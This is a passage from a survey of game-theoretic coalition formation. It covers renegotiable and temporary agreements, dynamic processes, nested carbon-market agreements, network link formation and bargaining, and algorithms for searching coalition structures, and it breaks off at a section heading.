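Renegotiable and temporary agreements differ in who can veto a change. Under renegotiable agreements, a move needs the approval of everyone whose coalition it changes and everyone whose share a coalition wants to reallocate. A player who suffers only through an externality has no veto. In the structure 23|1, players 2 and 3 can dissolve their pair without asking player 1, although this cuts her payoff from 16 to 6. But player 1 cannot leave the grand coalition unless players 2 and 3 release her. Under a temporary agreement, she can leave when it expires.

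### A process that players predict correctly

Konishi and Ray (2000), in *Coalition formation as a dynamic process*, a working paper published in a journal in 2003, introduced the approach on which much later work builds. A state describes which coalitions exist and what each player currently earns. For every pair of states, the model specifies which groups can move the players from one to the other. Players also hold beliefs about how likely each move is. Player i's value in state x is then

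Vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) + d × Σ p(x, y) Vᵢ(y),

where uᵢ(x) is her payoff in the current period, p(x, y) is the probability that the next state is y, and the sum runs over all states. With a small d she looks mainly at the immediate result of a move, like the players in Hart and Kurz's model. With d close to 1 she looks mainly at where the process will lead.

In equilibrium, a group moves only when doing so raises its members' values, and it never chooses a move if all its members prefer another one available to it. The probabilities that result from these choices must match those the players used to calculate their values. Because players weigh each possible ending by its actual probability, the model avoids the choice between optimism and pessimism that divided the farsighted theories.

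*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) measures foresight by counting the steps a country looks ahead instead of by discounting. In its model, a country that looks τ steps ahead takes part in a sequence of moves only if its value after those steps is at least what it could get alone. A country that looks one step ahead is short-sighted.

### Deviation and bargaining in one framework

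In Konishi and Ray's model, the state must change if some group would strictly gain by moving, but no protocol determines which group acts. Ray and Vohra add a protocol that picks an active group in each period and the players it may invite as partners. The group proposes a new state, the partners respond in turn, and the state stays the same if any of them refuses.

In equilibrium, no member of the active group would do better if nothing changed, and no partner would do better by refusing the proposal. The active group also has no other acceptable proposal that all its members prefer.

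Both traditions of coalition theory, blocking and bargaining, fit this description. In the blocking approach, the active group can have several members but no partners, so it acts on its own. In a bargaining game, the active group is always one player, who needs the consent of others. The irreversible games of Bloch and of Ray and Vohra also fit, if the protocol never again calls on players who have joined a coalition. Ray and Vohra point out that nobody has explored the cases in between, in which a group of several players looks for further partners.

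### The public-goods example over time

In this framework, we can keep the payoffs fixed and change only how long agreements bind. Suppose the payoffs in the public-goods example are now payoffs per period.

Without revision, player 1 stands alone while players 2 and 3 form a pair, as in the irreversible bargaining games, and the payoffs stay at 16, 7 and 7.

**Renegotiable agreements.** Players 2 and 3 can now respond to player 1's departure either by keeping their pair and earning 7 each per period, or by dissolving it, earning 6 each for one period, and then signing an agreement with player 1 that gives each player 12. Dissolving the pair costs each of them 1 once and gains them 5 in every later period, which is worthwhile if d is above 1/6. Player 1 cannot leave the new agreement without their consent. If she expects this response, she gains little by leaving, so she signs at the start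 if she is patient.

The response works only if player 1 signs as soon as the pair breaks up. Suppose she can commit to staying out for a long time. Ray and Vohra represent this by a lower discount factor d, since each period then lasts longer. Players 2 and 3 may now prefer to offer her more than 16 to rejoin. Full cooperation earns 6 more than 23|1, and an equal split of that gain would give 18 to player 1 and 9 to each of the others. If player 1 would accept 18 immediately, and would also sign for 12 after a break-up, the pair should offer her 18 when d is below 1/2 and break up when it is above.

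Either way, the players end up with the full 36. But if the others win player 1 back, she keeps a permanent reward for having stood alone first, and the group loses 6 in every period before she returns.

**One-period agreements.** When every agreement expires after one period, player 1 can leave without permission. Ray and Vohra assume that when all three players are alone, the group of all three has the first chance to act. A deserter then earns 16 for one period and 6 in the next, after one of her former partners has ended the pair, and returns to 12 in the third. She would have earned 12 in each period by staying, so she stays if

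12 + 12d > 16 + 6d,

which means that d must be above 2/3. Full cooperation is then the only state that can last. The state 23|1 cannot last, because player 2 can leave the pair, earn 6 and then 12, and at worst find herself back in the same pair. That is better than earning 7 throughout if d is above 1/5. The farsighted stable set allowed either state to last because it left out these temporary gains.

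This success depends on the payoffs. If a lone player earned 19 instead of 16, she would gain by leaving however patient she was, since 19 + 6d is larger than 12 + 12d for every d below 1. The players would then repeat a cycle in which all three cooperate, one leaves, and the remaining pair breaks up. Ignoring discounting, each player would average 9.67 per period instead of 12.

| Kind of agreement | Where the process leads | Long-run payoffs |
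|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 23\|1 | 16, 7, 7 |
| Renegotiable, pair breaks up or threatens to | full cooperation | 12, 12, 12 |
| Renegotiable, pair wins player 1 back | full cooperation after a delay | 18, 9, 9 with an equal split of the gain |
| One period, d above 2/3 | full cooperation | 12, 12, 12 |
| One period, a lone player earns 19 | an endless cycle | 9.67 each on average |

Winning a deserter back is also harder with temporary agreements. If player 1 returns for a higher payoff, player 2 can then leave and demand the same. Player 1 therefore cannot count on keeping what the others promised her, and may refuse to return.

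### Efficiency without externalities

Renegotiation also changes the outcomes of bargaining games in which a coalition's worth doesn't depend on outsiders. In the earlier example, where each pair is worth 1 and all three players together are worth 1.2, permanent agreements left the third player out because she asked for more than the 0.2 she would add.

When agreements can be renegotiated, two players still form a pair first. They can then safely admit the third player, because she cannot lure either of them away without the other's consent. Their existing agreement protects their payoffs, so the three players bargain only over the additional 0.2. They eventually reach the efficient total, but lose 0.2 in each period before the third player joins.

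As Ray and Vohra report, Daniel Seidmann and Eyal Winter in 1998 and Okada in 2000 proved that renegotiation leads to an efficient outcome in superadditive games if players use stationary strategies. Kyle Hyndman and Ray removed both conditions in 2007. They showed that without externalities the process always settles down, even if players' strategies depend on past play. If the number of states is finite, it settles at an efficient state in every pure-strategy equilibrium with "benign" players, who prefer that others gain when their own payoff is the same either way.

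An example with four players shows why the last condition matters. Players 1 and 2 are worth 1 together, as are players 3 and 4, and all four are worth 3. Every other group is worth nothing. In one equilibrium the players stop at 12|34 and never collect the remaining unit. Anyone who rejects a proposal for full cooperation then demands the whole remaining unit for herself, and the others reject that demand. No proposer can improve her own payoff, so nobody has a reason to make a better offer.

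A benign player would make such a proposal anyway. The others would refuse it only if they expected something better, and the existing agreements ensure that nobody can lose. Ray and Vohra consider the assumption that players are benign mild, since experiments have found people willing to give up some of their own money for an efficient result.

### Efficiency with externalities

With externalities, players can remain in a bad state even if they are patient and can renegotiate. In Ray and Vohra's example of a failed partnership, players 1 and 2 are partners and earn 5 each, while player 3 earns nothing. Each would earn 6 if all three stood alone. But players 2 and 3 could then form a partnership that pays them 10 each and leaves player 1 with nothing. Player 1 foresees this and refuses to release player 2, so the partnership lasts.

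Players 2 and 3 could solve the problem by promising not to work together, much as an employee leaving a firm may sign a clause against joining a rival. They could also pay player 1 to agree to end the partnership, since player 1 would lose 5 per period and players 2 and 3 together would gain 15.

Such upfront payments can also do harm. Suppose each of three players earns 6 alone, and any two can form a partnership that pays them 5 each and leaves the outsider with nothing. Without upfront payments, the players settle at 6 each. With them, two players may deliberately form a partnership, each giving up 1 per period, so that the outsider will pay them to end it. Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2005 that every stationary equilibrium of such a game is inefficient if every player is equally likely to propose. The players return to earning 6 each, but two of them soon form a partnership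 again to collect another payment.

Ray and Vohra report two sets of conditions under which every stationary equilibrium becomes efficient in the long run:

- **With upfront payments:** the number of states is finite, and there is an efficient state from which no series of moves can hurt a player who takes no part in them. This is Gomes and Jehiel's result.
- **Without upfront payments:** the grand coalition can give every player at least what she gets in any other state. This is Hyndman and Ray's result.

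The public-goods example meets the second condition if the grand coalition can divide its 36 freely, since no other structure earns more than 30. Renegotiation in that example therefore always leads to full cooperation eventually. The condition also holds whenever the payoffs come from a game in which the grand coalition can coordinate everybody's actions, because it can copy whatever separate groups would do. The condition fails if large groups are less productive, as in the failed partnership, where all three together earn nothing.

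Without either condition, the number of players matters. Hyndman and Ray proved that, under mild assumptions, three-player games with patient players always have a stationary equilibrium that leads to an efficient outcome from at least one starting state. In the failed partnership, for example, players who start alone form the productive pair 23 at once. But Hyndman and Ray also constructed a four-player game in which every stationary equilibrium is inefficient from every starting state, however close d is to 1.

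### Nested agreements and carbon markets

Heitzig's *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) applies Konishi and Ray's approach to agreements that contain earlier agreements. Its main example is countries that link their carbon markets, where firms trade emission permits, and coordinate their emission limits. Two countries might link first and later join a third as a bloc. The grand coalition here is a single global market.

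In each period, existing blocs or single countries can either sign a new agreement, which needs the approval of everyone it covers, or end an existing one. Ending an agreement also ends every larger agreement built on it, because one of the larger agreement's signatories no longer exists. Heitzig considers two rules for ending an agreement, one requiring the consent of everyone in the outermost agreement affected and the other letting any member end the agreement alone.

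The signatories of a new agreement divide what it adds to their joint payoff, in fixed or varying proportions that give everyone a positive share. The order of signing therefore affects the payoffs. In the public-goods example with equal shares, all three players get 12 if they sign together. If players 2 and 3 sign first, they get 7 each while player 1 gets 16. When player 1 joins later, the joint payoff rises by 6, which the three split equally. Player 1 ends up with 18 and the others with 9 each, so every player would like to join last.

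Heitzig finds the same advantage in a computed example with four Cournot firms. The least efficient firm earns 2.28 when nobody cooperates and 4.31 when all four sign at once, but 4.97 when it joins a cartel that the other three have already formed.

Players agree to a move only if they value it at least as much as what they expect from continued negotiation. They also reject a move if some of the players whose consent it needs could make another move that all of them prefer. Any player can call for staying put, and each player's favourite among the remaining moves has some chance of happening. Heitzig shows that these conditions describe the outcome of a bargaining game in which one player makes a proposal, others can put substitutes to a vote, and the final decision must be unanimous.

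### Why full cooperation lasts

Heitzig proved that, for any discount factor, players who reach full cooperation never leave it. The proof is short if ending an agreement requires everyone's consent, because all the players would have to gain by leaving, and their total payoff is already as high as it can be.

If one member can end an agreement alone, she could end the global agreement in two ways. She could cancel it directly, which would return everybody to the state before they signed it, but she signed because she preferred the global agreement to that state. Or she could cancel an earlier agreement inside it, such as a link between two countries, which would end the global one as well. She could have reached the same state by cancelling the link one step earlier, and if she had preferred that state, she would have done so instead of signing the global agreement.

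The result depends heavily on the rule that ending an agreement ends it for everybody. If one country leaves a global agreement that all signed together, every country is alone again, as in Hart and Kurz's model γ. Heitzig does not analyse the case in which one country withdraws and the others keep cooperating, where a deserter gets 16 in the public-goods example. Real treaties often continue after a member leaves. The Paris climate agreement lets any party withdraw, and it stayed in force for the others when the United States left.

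### Whether full cooperation forms

Heitzig also proved that the process can rest only at full cooperation, apart from a technical condition on ties when one member can end an agreement alone. The players therefore either reach full cooperation or keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements for ever. Heitzig rules out such cycles in several cases:

- **Impatient players:** if every agreement benefits its signatories and d is small enough, nobody ends an agreement, and n players reach full cooperation in at most n − 1 moves.
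- **Three players:** for any d, a cycle would require a pair to form and later dissolve. The members who formed it must have gained by doing so, and at least one of them would have to gain again by returning to the state they left.
- **Low stakes:** for any number of players and any d, full cooperation forms if each player prefers her worst version of it to the best alternative, and nobody can end an agreement without the others' consent.
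- **Sharing long-term gains:** if signatories divide the gain in their long-run values instead of the gain per period, and every agreement leaves them jointly no worse off in the long run, full cooperation forms in at most n − 1 moves.

The public-goods example fails the third condition, because a player may get only 9 under full cooperation but 16 by standing alone. Full cooperation still forms, because the three-player result covers this example. The fourth condition is hard to check in advance, because the long-run values depend on how the players behave.

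All these results except the one for low stakes assume unlimited side payments. To give player 1 her 18, players 2 and 3 must each give up 3 of the 12 they would get from an equal division. If they could not pay that much, player 1 might prefer to stay outside, and the process could settle at less than full cooperation.

### A cycle among four players

An earlier version of the conditions allowed a cycle with four players. In Heitzig's example, the whole group earns 256 per period and d is 0.5. Players 3 and 4 earn 112 and 128 when everyone is alone. Players 1 and 2 can take this income by uniting, and players 3 and 4 can win it back by uniting too. The cycle passes through the four states in the order shown.

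| Coalition structure | Payoffs of players 1 to 4 | What happens next | Payoffs if all four signed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1\|2\|3\|4 | 0, 0, 112, 128 | 1 and 2 unite | 4, 4, 116, 132 |
| 12\|3\|4 | 120, 120, 0, 0 | 3 and 4 unite | 124, 124, 4, 4 |
| 12\|34 | 0, 0, 120, 120 | 1 and 2 separate | 4, 4, 124, 124 |
| 1\|2\|34 | 0, 0, −8, 8 | 3 and 4 separate | 64, 64, 56, 72 |

The total averages only 180 over the cycle. Yet in each of the first three states, two players refuse a global agreement because it would fix the division while they are in a weak position. For example, players 1 and 2 would get 4 each by signing in the first state, but the cycle is worth 32 per period to each of them after discounting. In the last state, all four would gain by signing compared with continuing from there, but players 3 and 4 would gain even more by separating. Players 1 and 2 would sign in the second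 state, and players 3 and 4 in the third, but each time the other pair can veto the agreement.

The earlier conditions did not count staying put as a move a player could call for. Once it counts, no process can follow a cycle on a fixed schedule. A player's value must return to its starting level by the end of each cycle, so it has to fall at some step, and she would rather stay put at that point. For example, players 3 and 4 expect 75.2 and 84.8 per period when everyone is alone, but only 38.4 and 41.6 once players 1 and 2 unite. Since a player's favourite move always has some chance of happening, the process may stay where it is, and its next step is no longer certain.

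A cycle could still occur if the players moved round it at random. Heitzig simulated players who sometimes make mistakes, under the rule that a single member can end an agreement. The cycle took up at most about 18% of the time, and this share fell towards zero as mistakes became rarer. Heitzig simulated only one set of payoffs, so other games might have random cycles.

Whether full cooperation can fail to form therefore remains open. The hardest case combines agreements that any member can end, division of the gain per period, and a discount factor close to 1. Patience does not help here, because patient players lose almost nothing from another period without full cooperation and can hold out for a better division. Faster negotiation has the same effect because it shortens the periods, and Heitzig expects software that negotiates for countries or firms to cut them from years to seconds.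 Heitzig has neither proved that full cooperation must form in this case nor found an example in which it does not.

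## Links instead of groups: coalition formation on networks, 1977–2026

The models so far divide the players into separate groups and assume that everyone in a group deals with everyone else in it. Many real arrangements don't fit this pattern. Feinberg (1998), in *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable*, points out that a left-wing party and a right-wing party may refuse to govern as a pair but agree to join a government that includes a centre party. Writing that government as the coalition 123 hides the fact that the left and right parties cooperate only through the centre party, which may have more power as a result.

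A network keeps this information. A link joins two players who deal with each other directly, and two players are connected if a chain of links leads from one to the other. Three players can form eight networks: one without links, three with one link, three with two links, and the complete network, in which every pair has a link. The connected groups form a coalition structure, so the three networks with two links and the complete network all correspond to 123.

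### What a position in a network is worth

To choose their links, players need to know what they would get in each network. Myerson, in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977), started from a characteristic function and assumed that a coalition can earn its worth only if links among its own members connect them. He looked for a payoff rule that meets two conditions:

- **Whole worth:** each connected group shares exactly what it can earn.
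- **Equal gains:** a link changes the payoffs of the two players it joins by the same amount.

The Myerson value is the only rule that meets both conditions. *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions* (Aumann and Myerson, 1988) gives an example of how the conditions determine the payoffs. A single player is worth 0, any pair 60, and all three players together 72.

| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
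|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 and 23 | 14 | 44 | 14 | 72 |
| 12, 23 and 13 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

With the single link 12, players 1 and 2 must gain equally, so they get 30 each. Now add the link 23, and let e be what player 3 gains from it. Player 2 must gain the same, so she gets 30 + e. Players 1 and 2 must still gain equally from the link 12, so player 1 also gets e. The three payoffs total 72, so 3e + 30 = 72 and e = 14. When players 1 and 3 add the last link, each gains 10 and player 2 loses 20.

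The same procedure works for any network, because the links determine the differences between the players' payoffs and the group's worth determines the total. The Myerson value is also a Shapley value in which players arrive one at a time but can cooperate only if links among those present connect them. In the network with links 12 and 23, if player 1 arrives first and player 3 second, player 3 adds nothing because the two are not yet connected. Player 2 then adds all 72. Averaging each player's contributions over the six orders of arrival again gives 14, 44 and 14.

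If every member of a group has a link to every other, the Myerson value equals the Aumann–Drèze value, which ignores everything outside the group. With fewer links, it also reflects which members rely on others to connect them. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, notes that in Myerson's model a group earns the same total however its members are connected. In most applications, though, links cost something, so two networks that connect the same people can differ in value.

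### Why farsighted players stop at one link

In Aumann and Myerson's game, pairs of players take turns in a fixed order to decide whether to form a link. A link forms if both agree, and nobody can remove it afterwards. The order repeats until a full round passes without a new link. The players then receive their Myerson values. Ray and Vohra count this among the first models of farsighted players.

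Suppose players 1 and 2 have formed a link and get 30 each. Player 2 could raise her payoff to 44 by adding a link to player 3, who would accept because her own payoff would rise from 0 to 14. But players 1 and 3 would then link too, since each would get 24 instead of 14. Player 2 would end up with 24, less than the 30 she started with. She therefore refuses to link with player 3, and player 1 refuses for the same reason. The game ends with one link and a total payoff of 60, although all three together could earn 72.

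Short-sighted players would do better as a group, because they would add the second link to get the 44, then the third, and end up with the full 72. The example also formalizes Aumann and Drèze's informal argument for why two players might not invite a third, even one who would at first accept a small share. The invitation would let player 3 deal directly with player 1.

The players would go on to form all three links if together they were worth more than 90, because each would then get more than 30. The same worth-per-head condition appears in bargaining between patient players, although players in the linking game don't make offers about how to divide the worth.

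Any of the three pairs can form the link, depending on what players do when they are indifferent. *An ANC Payoff Function for Networks with Sequentially Nash Coherent Plans* (Nieva 2005) works through the three-player majority game with the pairs in the order 12, 23, 13, and the same steps apply here. If the first two pairs refuse, players 1 and 3 link, because otherwise they would get nothing. Player 3 is therefore indifferent between linking with player 2 and waiting for player 1.

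Nieva also questioned the fixed payoffs. In his version, two players considering a link bargain over how to divide the sum of their Myerson values. With three players, the complete network never forms if merging groups always increases their total earnings. Total earnings need not fall, though, since two links are enough to connect all three players.

### Parties that refuse to talk

Aumann and Myerson asked whether, in voting games, the members of a stable group are always all linked directly to each other. They showed that this holds for a small class of such games. Feinberg found a counterexample in a parliament of eight parties with 5, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 1 seats, where a government needs 12 of the 19. In Feinberg's stable network, a chain of links connects every pair of parties, but eight of the 28 possible links are missing.

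Party 8, which has one seat, shows why the gaps last. Its Myerson value is 5.5% of the total power. A link with party 4 would raise this to 5.8% and also help party 4. But it would reduce the power of parties 3 and 7, among others, which would respond with links of their own. That would leave party 8 with only 5.2%, so it refuses the link with party 4.

Feinberg proved that this network is stable whatever the order of the offers, but not that parties starting with no links would ever reach it. Hart and Kurz's players choose which coalition to join, whereas the parties here choose whether to deal with one another at all, and some gain by not dealing with allies.

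### Naming partners instead of groups

Links can also form in a single move, as in a game Myerson described in 1991. All players announce at the same time whom they want to deal with, and two players are linked if they name each other. This is Hart and Kurz's naming game with partners in place of groups, and it has the same weakness. The network without links is always a Nash equilibrium (Gilles 2019, *Building social networks under consent*). In the example with worths of 60 and 72, all eight networks are Nash equilibrium outcomes.

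Strong equilibrium, Hart and Kurz's remedy, rules out all eight networks. From the complete network, players 1 and 2 can both drop player 3 and get 30 each instead of 24. From the network with the single link 12, players 1 and 3 can add a link and get 44 and 14. If the players named groups, and each group divided its own worth, 12|3 would be stable, since player 1 could deal with player 3 only by leaving player 2 or letting player 3 into their pair. With links, player 1 can add player 3 and keep her separate link with player 2.

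Dutta, van den Nouweland and Tijs (1995), in *Link formation in cooperative situations*, a working paper published in a journal in 1998, used tests between these extremes. Two of them are:

- **Undominated Nash equilibrium:** no player uses an announcement if another one never gives her less and sometimes gives her more.
- **Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium:** a group's joint change counts only if no smaller part of the group would then gain by changing again.

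Both tests predict the complete network, or one with the same payoffs, for a large class of payoff rules, and the example shows why. If groups never lose by merging, a new link never hurts the two players it joins under the Myerson value, so a player loses nothing by naming everybody. The agreement between players 1 and 2 to drop player 3 is not safe, because player 3 still names both of them and player 1 could break the agreement, link with player 3 and get 44.

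The simultaneous game therefore predicts three links, whereas Aumann and Myerson's sequential game predicts one. In the sequential game, player 2 knows that linking with player 3 will lead players 1 and 3 to link too. In the simultaneous game, she takes the others' announcements as given, so she expects no reaction.

### Stable networks that waste value

*A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* by Jackson and Wolinsky (1996) applies a stability test directly to networks, without a game of announcements or offers. A network is pairwise stable if no player gains by cutting one of her links and if, whenever one of two unlinked players would gain from a link between them, the other would lose. The conditions differ because one player can cut a link alone, but two must agree to form one. In the example with worths of 60 and 72, only the complete network is pairwise stable.

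Jackson and Wolinsky also let the value of a network depend on its exact links, and they found a conflict between stability and efficiency. Suppose there are three players, and a network is worth 12 with one link, 13 with two, and 12 with three. The efficient network has two links. If interchangeable players get equal shares and each connected group divides exactly what it produces, the two linked players get 6 each in the one-link network, and all three players get 4 each in the three-link network.

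In the network with two links, the middle player must get at least 6, or she would cut a link and get 6 in the remaining pair. That leaves at most 7 for the two ends, or 3.5 each. They would rather link with each other and get 4 each, although this lowers the total from 13 to 12. So no way of dividing the 13 makes the efficient network stable.

The same argument, with slightly different numbers, proves a general theorem. For three or more players, no rule that ignores players' names and divides exactly each connected group's value among its members can guarantee that some efficient network is stable. One solution is to divide the total value equally among all players, linked or not, because everyone then wants the total to be as large as possible. But this pays people who contribute nothing, and the productive members of a group would have to accept the loss.

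Another rule, equal division within each connected group, always leaves at least one stable network. Choosing the connected group with the highest value per head, then repeating among the remaining players, produces one. In the example, this gives one link, and its two players get 6 each. Ray and Vohra's procedure for identical players works in much the same way.

### Costs, contacts and co-authors

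Links with costs create other conflicts, because they affect players who take no part in forming them. In Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model, a direct contact is worth b, a contact's contact is worth b², and so on, where b is between 0 and 1. Each link costs each of its two players c. When c is moderately high, the efficient network is a star, in which one central player is linked to everyone else and there are no other links.

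Take four players with b = 0.5 and c = 0.6. In the star, each outer player gets 0.5 − 0.6 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.4, because the centre connects her to two indirect contacts. The centre loses 0.1 on each of her three links and gets −0.3. The total payoff of 0.9 is the highest possible, but the centre would cut her links, and the only stable network has no links. Payments to the centre could give her a reason to keep the links, but such payments are unusual among friends.

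Payments can themselves cause waste, as a version with a firm and three workers shows. The workers' network produces the firm's output, and each worker bargains separately over her wage, as in Stole and Zwiebel's model. Let b = 0.8 and c = 0.2.

| Workers' links | Output after link costs | Middle worker | Each other worker | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 3.68 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
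| three | 3.60 | – | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The firm prefers a network with three links to one with two, even though the third link costs more than it adds to output. With two links, the middle worker is hard to do without and can bargain for a high wage. The third link makes all the workers equally replaceable.

In a model of co-authors, new links harm existing partners. Each researcher divides her time equally among her joint papers, and a paper benefits when both authors give it more time. With four researchers, the efficient arrangement is two separate pairs, in which everyone gets 3. But if one researcher from each pair also starts a paper with the other, those two get 3.25 each, while their original partners fall to 2. The only stable network links everybody, and each researcher gets 2.33. Too many links form here for the same reason that ventures grow too large for their members under open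 membership: the people who form a link or join a venture ignore the loss to others.

### One link at a time, or several

Pairwise stability tests only one link at a time, which matters in the public-goods example. Suppose each connected group cooperates and shares its payoff equally. With one link, the two linked players get 7 each and the third gets 16. With two or three links, all three players get 12 each.

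The networks with one link are pairwise stable, because the outsider's payoff would fall from 16 to 12 if she joined. The networks with two links are not, because a player at the end can cut her only link and get 16. The complete network is pairwise stable only because a player who cuts one link is still connected to the group through the other. If she could cut both at once, she would get 16, and full cooperation would fail as it does in model δ.

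Jackson and van den Nouweland, in *Strongly stable networks*, allow any group to rearrange its links. When networks that are stable against such changes exist, they are exactly the efficient ones. None exists in the game with worths of 60 and 72, because any two players can leave the third and get 30 each.

Jean-Jacques Herings, Ana Mauleon and Vincent Vannetelbosch extended this approach to farsighted players in 2009. Under their definition, a set of networks is stable if it meets three conditions. Players considering leaving the set must expect that they could end up back at a network in it where they are no better off than before. A farsighted path must lead into the set from every network outside it. No smaller set within it may meet the first two conditions. In the game with worths of 60 and 72, one such set consists of the three single-link networks and the complete network.

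The complete network survives because, although players can now cut links, they must do so one at a time. Players 1 and 2 would each get 30 instead of 24 if both dropped player 3. But once player 1 has cut her link to player 3, player 2 is in the middle, gets 44, and has no reason to cut the other link to player 3. Farsighted players therefore stay at one link if they start there, but do not return to it from the complete network.

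### Bargaining when the links are fixed

Some links take so long to build that players treat them as given while they bargain. For example, a manufacturer can buy only from suppliers whose parts fit its machines. In *Bargaining in Stationary Networks*, Manea (2011) asks how much each player gets in such a network when only linked pairs can trade, so that every coalition is a pair.

In each period, chance selects one link and then one of its two players, who proposes a division of one unit. If the other accepts, both leave with their shares, and two new players take their places in the next period. If she refuses, both stay. With discount factor d, player i expects

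vᵢ = (1 − Σ pᵢⱼ/2) d vᵢ + Σ (pᵢⱼ/2) × max(1 − d vⱼ, d vᵢ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that chance selects the link between i and j, and the sums run over the players linked to i. The last term is what i gets as the proposer. She can offer j the least that j will accept, d vⱼ, and keep the rest, or wait if that is worth more. In all other cases she gets d vᵢ, the value of waiting.

Suppose a middle player has links to two ends, and chance is equally likely to select either link. If M is the middle player's expected payoff and E is that of each end, then

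M = ½ dM + ½ (1 − dE) and E = ¾ dE + ¼ (1 − dM),

which gives M = 2/(4 − d) and E = 1/(4 − d). With d = 0.9, the middle player expects 0.65 and each end 0.32. As d approaches 1, these payoffs approach 2/3 and 1/3.

Although the two ends compete for the middle player, she does not get the whole unit, because an end who misses one deal can wait for the next middle player. If players who left were not replaced, the first deal would leave the other end with nothing. With d = 0.9, the middle player would then expect 0.85 and each end 0.08. As d approaches 1, her share would approach the whole unit, which is also what the core gives her. Manea's assumption of replacement therefore suits a market with a steady flow of buyers and sellers better than a single negotiation.

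Manea proved that these expected payoffs are the same in every subgame perfect equilibrium, even if players can react to past play. The results for general coalitions are much weaker. Theorists usually have to assume stationary strategies, and even then Evdokimov's 2026 examples have several possible equilibrium payoffs.

### Who is scarce?

For patient players, Manea gives a way to find the payoffs without solving the equations. The method considers every set of players who have no links with one another and computes its shortage ratio, which is the number of the set's partners divided by the number of its members. The set with the lowest ratio r is in the weakest position. If r is below 1, each of its members gets r/(1 + r) and each partner gets 1/(1 + r). The method then removes all these players and repeats with the rest. When no ratio below 1 remains, everyone left gets 1/2.

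In one of Manea's examples, player 1 has links to players 3, 4 and 5, and player 2 has a link only to player 5. Players 3 and 4 both depend on player 1, so their ratio of partners to players is 1/2. They get 1/3 each, and player 1 gets 2/3. Players 2 and 5 remain and get 1/2 each. Players 1 and 5 are linked but never trade when they are patient, because player 1 can get more from 3 or 4, and player 5 can get more from 2. Bargaining therefore splits the network into two separate markets, one with players 1, 3 and 4 and the other with players 2 and 5.

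A link between players 2 and 4 would merge these markets. Players 3, 4 and 5 would then have two partners between them, a ratio of 2/3, so each would get 2/5, and players 1 and 2 would get 3/5 each. Player 3 would gain without forming any link herself, while player 5's share would fall from 1/2 to 2/5.

How many links a player has is therefore a poor guide to her bargaining power. Suppose there are four sellers, each with two buyers who can trade only with her, and a ninth buyer who can trade with all four. The nine buyers have four partners in total, so every buyer gets 4/13, including the one with four links. Each seller can always turn to her own two buyers, so the well-connected buyer cannot play the sellers off against one another.

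### Larger coalitions and players who do not return

Dilip Abreu and Manea studied the same kind of bargaining in 2012 without replacing the players who leave. A deal between two players can then leave others without a partner. If four players stand in a row, with links 12, 23 and 34, they can make two deals worth 2 in total. If players 2 and 3 deal first, players 1 and 4 have nobody to deal with, and the total is 1. For any network, Abreu and Manea constructed equilibria in which patient players come close to the highest possible total, but these rely on rewards and punishments for past behaviour, so efficiency requires the kind of strategy that most bargaining models exclude.

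In *Searching and Bargaining with Middlemen*, Nguyen, Subramanian and Berry (2013) model markets in which producers and consumers trade through middlemen. They examine how the network affects competition among the middlemen, delays in trade and the division of the gains.

In 2015 Thành Nguyen extended Manea's approach from pairs to coalitions of any size. In each period, a random draw selects a feasible coalition and one of its members, who proposes how to divide the coalition's worth. If all the members accept, they leave and identical players replace them. The network can determine which coalitions are feasible, for instance by requiring links among their members. Nguyen showed that the stationary equilibria are the solutions of a convex optimisation problem, where any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. This makes the payoffs much easier to compute than in most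 bargaining games, although the number of coalitions can still grow very quickly with the number of players.

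## Many agents: computing and learning which coalitions form, 1999–2026

Delivery companies can save money by sharing trucks. In the 1990s computer scientists began to design software agents that would arrange such partnerships without human negotiators. They soon found that the number of coalition structures grows very quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents can form 115,975 structures and twenty can form more than 51 trillion, although twenty agents can form only about a million different coalitions.

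### Searching for the best structure

The first task was to find the coalition structure with the highest total worth. This is easy if groups never lose by merging, because the grand coalition is then the best. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, by Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (conference paper 1998, journal article 1999), studied cases in which merging may lower total worth. A larger group has to communicate more, for example, and its joint planning problem may take too long to solve.

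"Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees" (1999) shows that, if no coalition has negative worth, a search can guarantee a structure worth at least 1/*a* of the maximum without examining every structure, where *a* is the number of agents. The search covers the grand coalition and every division of the agents into two groups, which makes 2ᵃ⁻¹ structures. Every possible coalition appears in one of them, so no coalition is worth more than the best total found. Since the optimal structure contains at most *a* coalitions, its worth is at most *a* times that total.

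The guarantee is weak when each agent is worth 1 alone and every larger group is worth nothing. Ten agents could then earn 10, but the search has found only 1. Checking one more structure, with every agent alone, rules out this case and doubles the guarantee. The search then moves to structures with one group fewer, and so on. Their theorem gives these figures for ten agents.

| Structures examined | Share of the best total guaranteed |
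|---|---|
| 511 or fewer | none |
| 512 | 1/10 |
| 513 | 1/5 |
| 1,308 | 1/3 |
| 30,015 | 1/2 |
| 115,975 | all of it |

A search must cover every coalition to guarantee how close its result is to the optimum, because a coalition it missed could be worth more than all the others together. According to *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014), Sandholm and colleagues were the first to give such a guarantee for a search that can be stopped at any time. But the number of structures examined in the first step doubles with each additional agent and exceeds 500 million with thirty agents.

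Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues report in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (2025) that exact methods still stop at around thirty agents. Their program handles thousands by giving up the guarantee of finding the best structure. It splits or merges groups to form new structures, always continuing from the most valuable of the structures it has just generated. Whenever it finds a new best structure, it also tests those on a path between the old best and the new one, since small changes to two good structures may produce a better one.

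### The best structure and the one that agents choose

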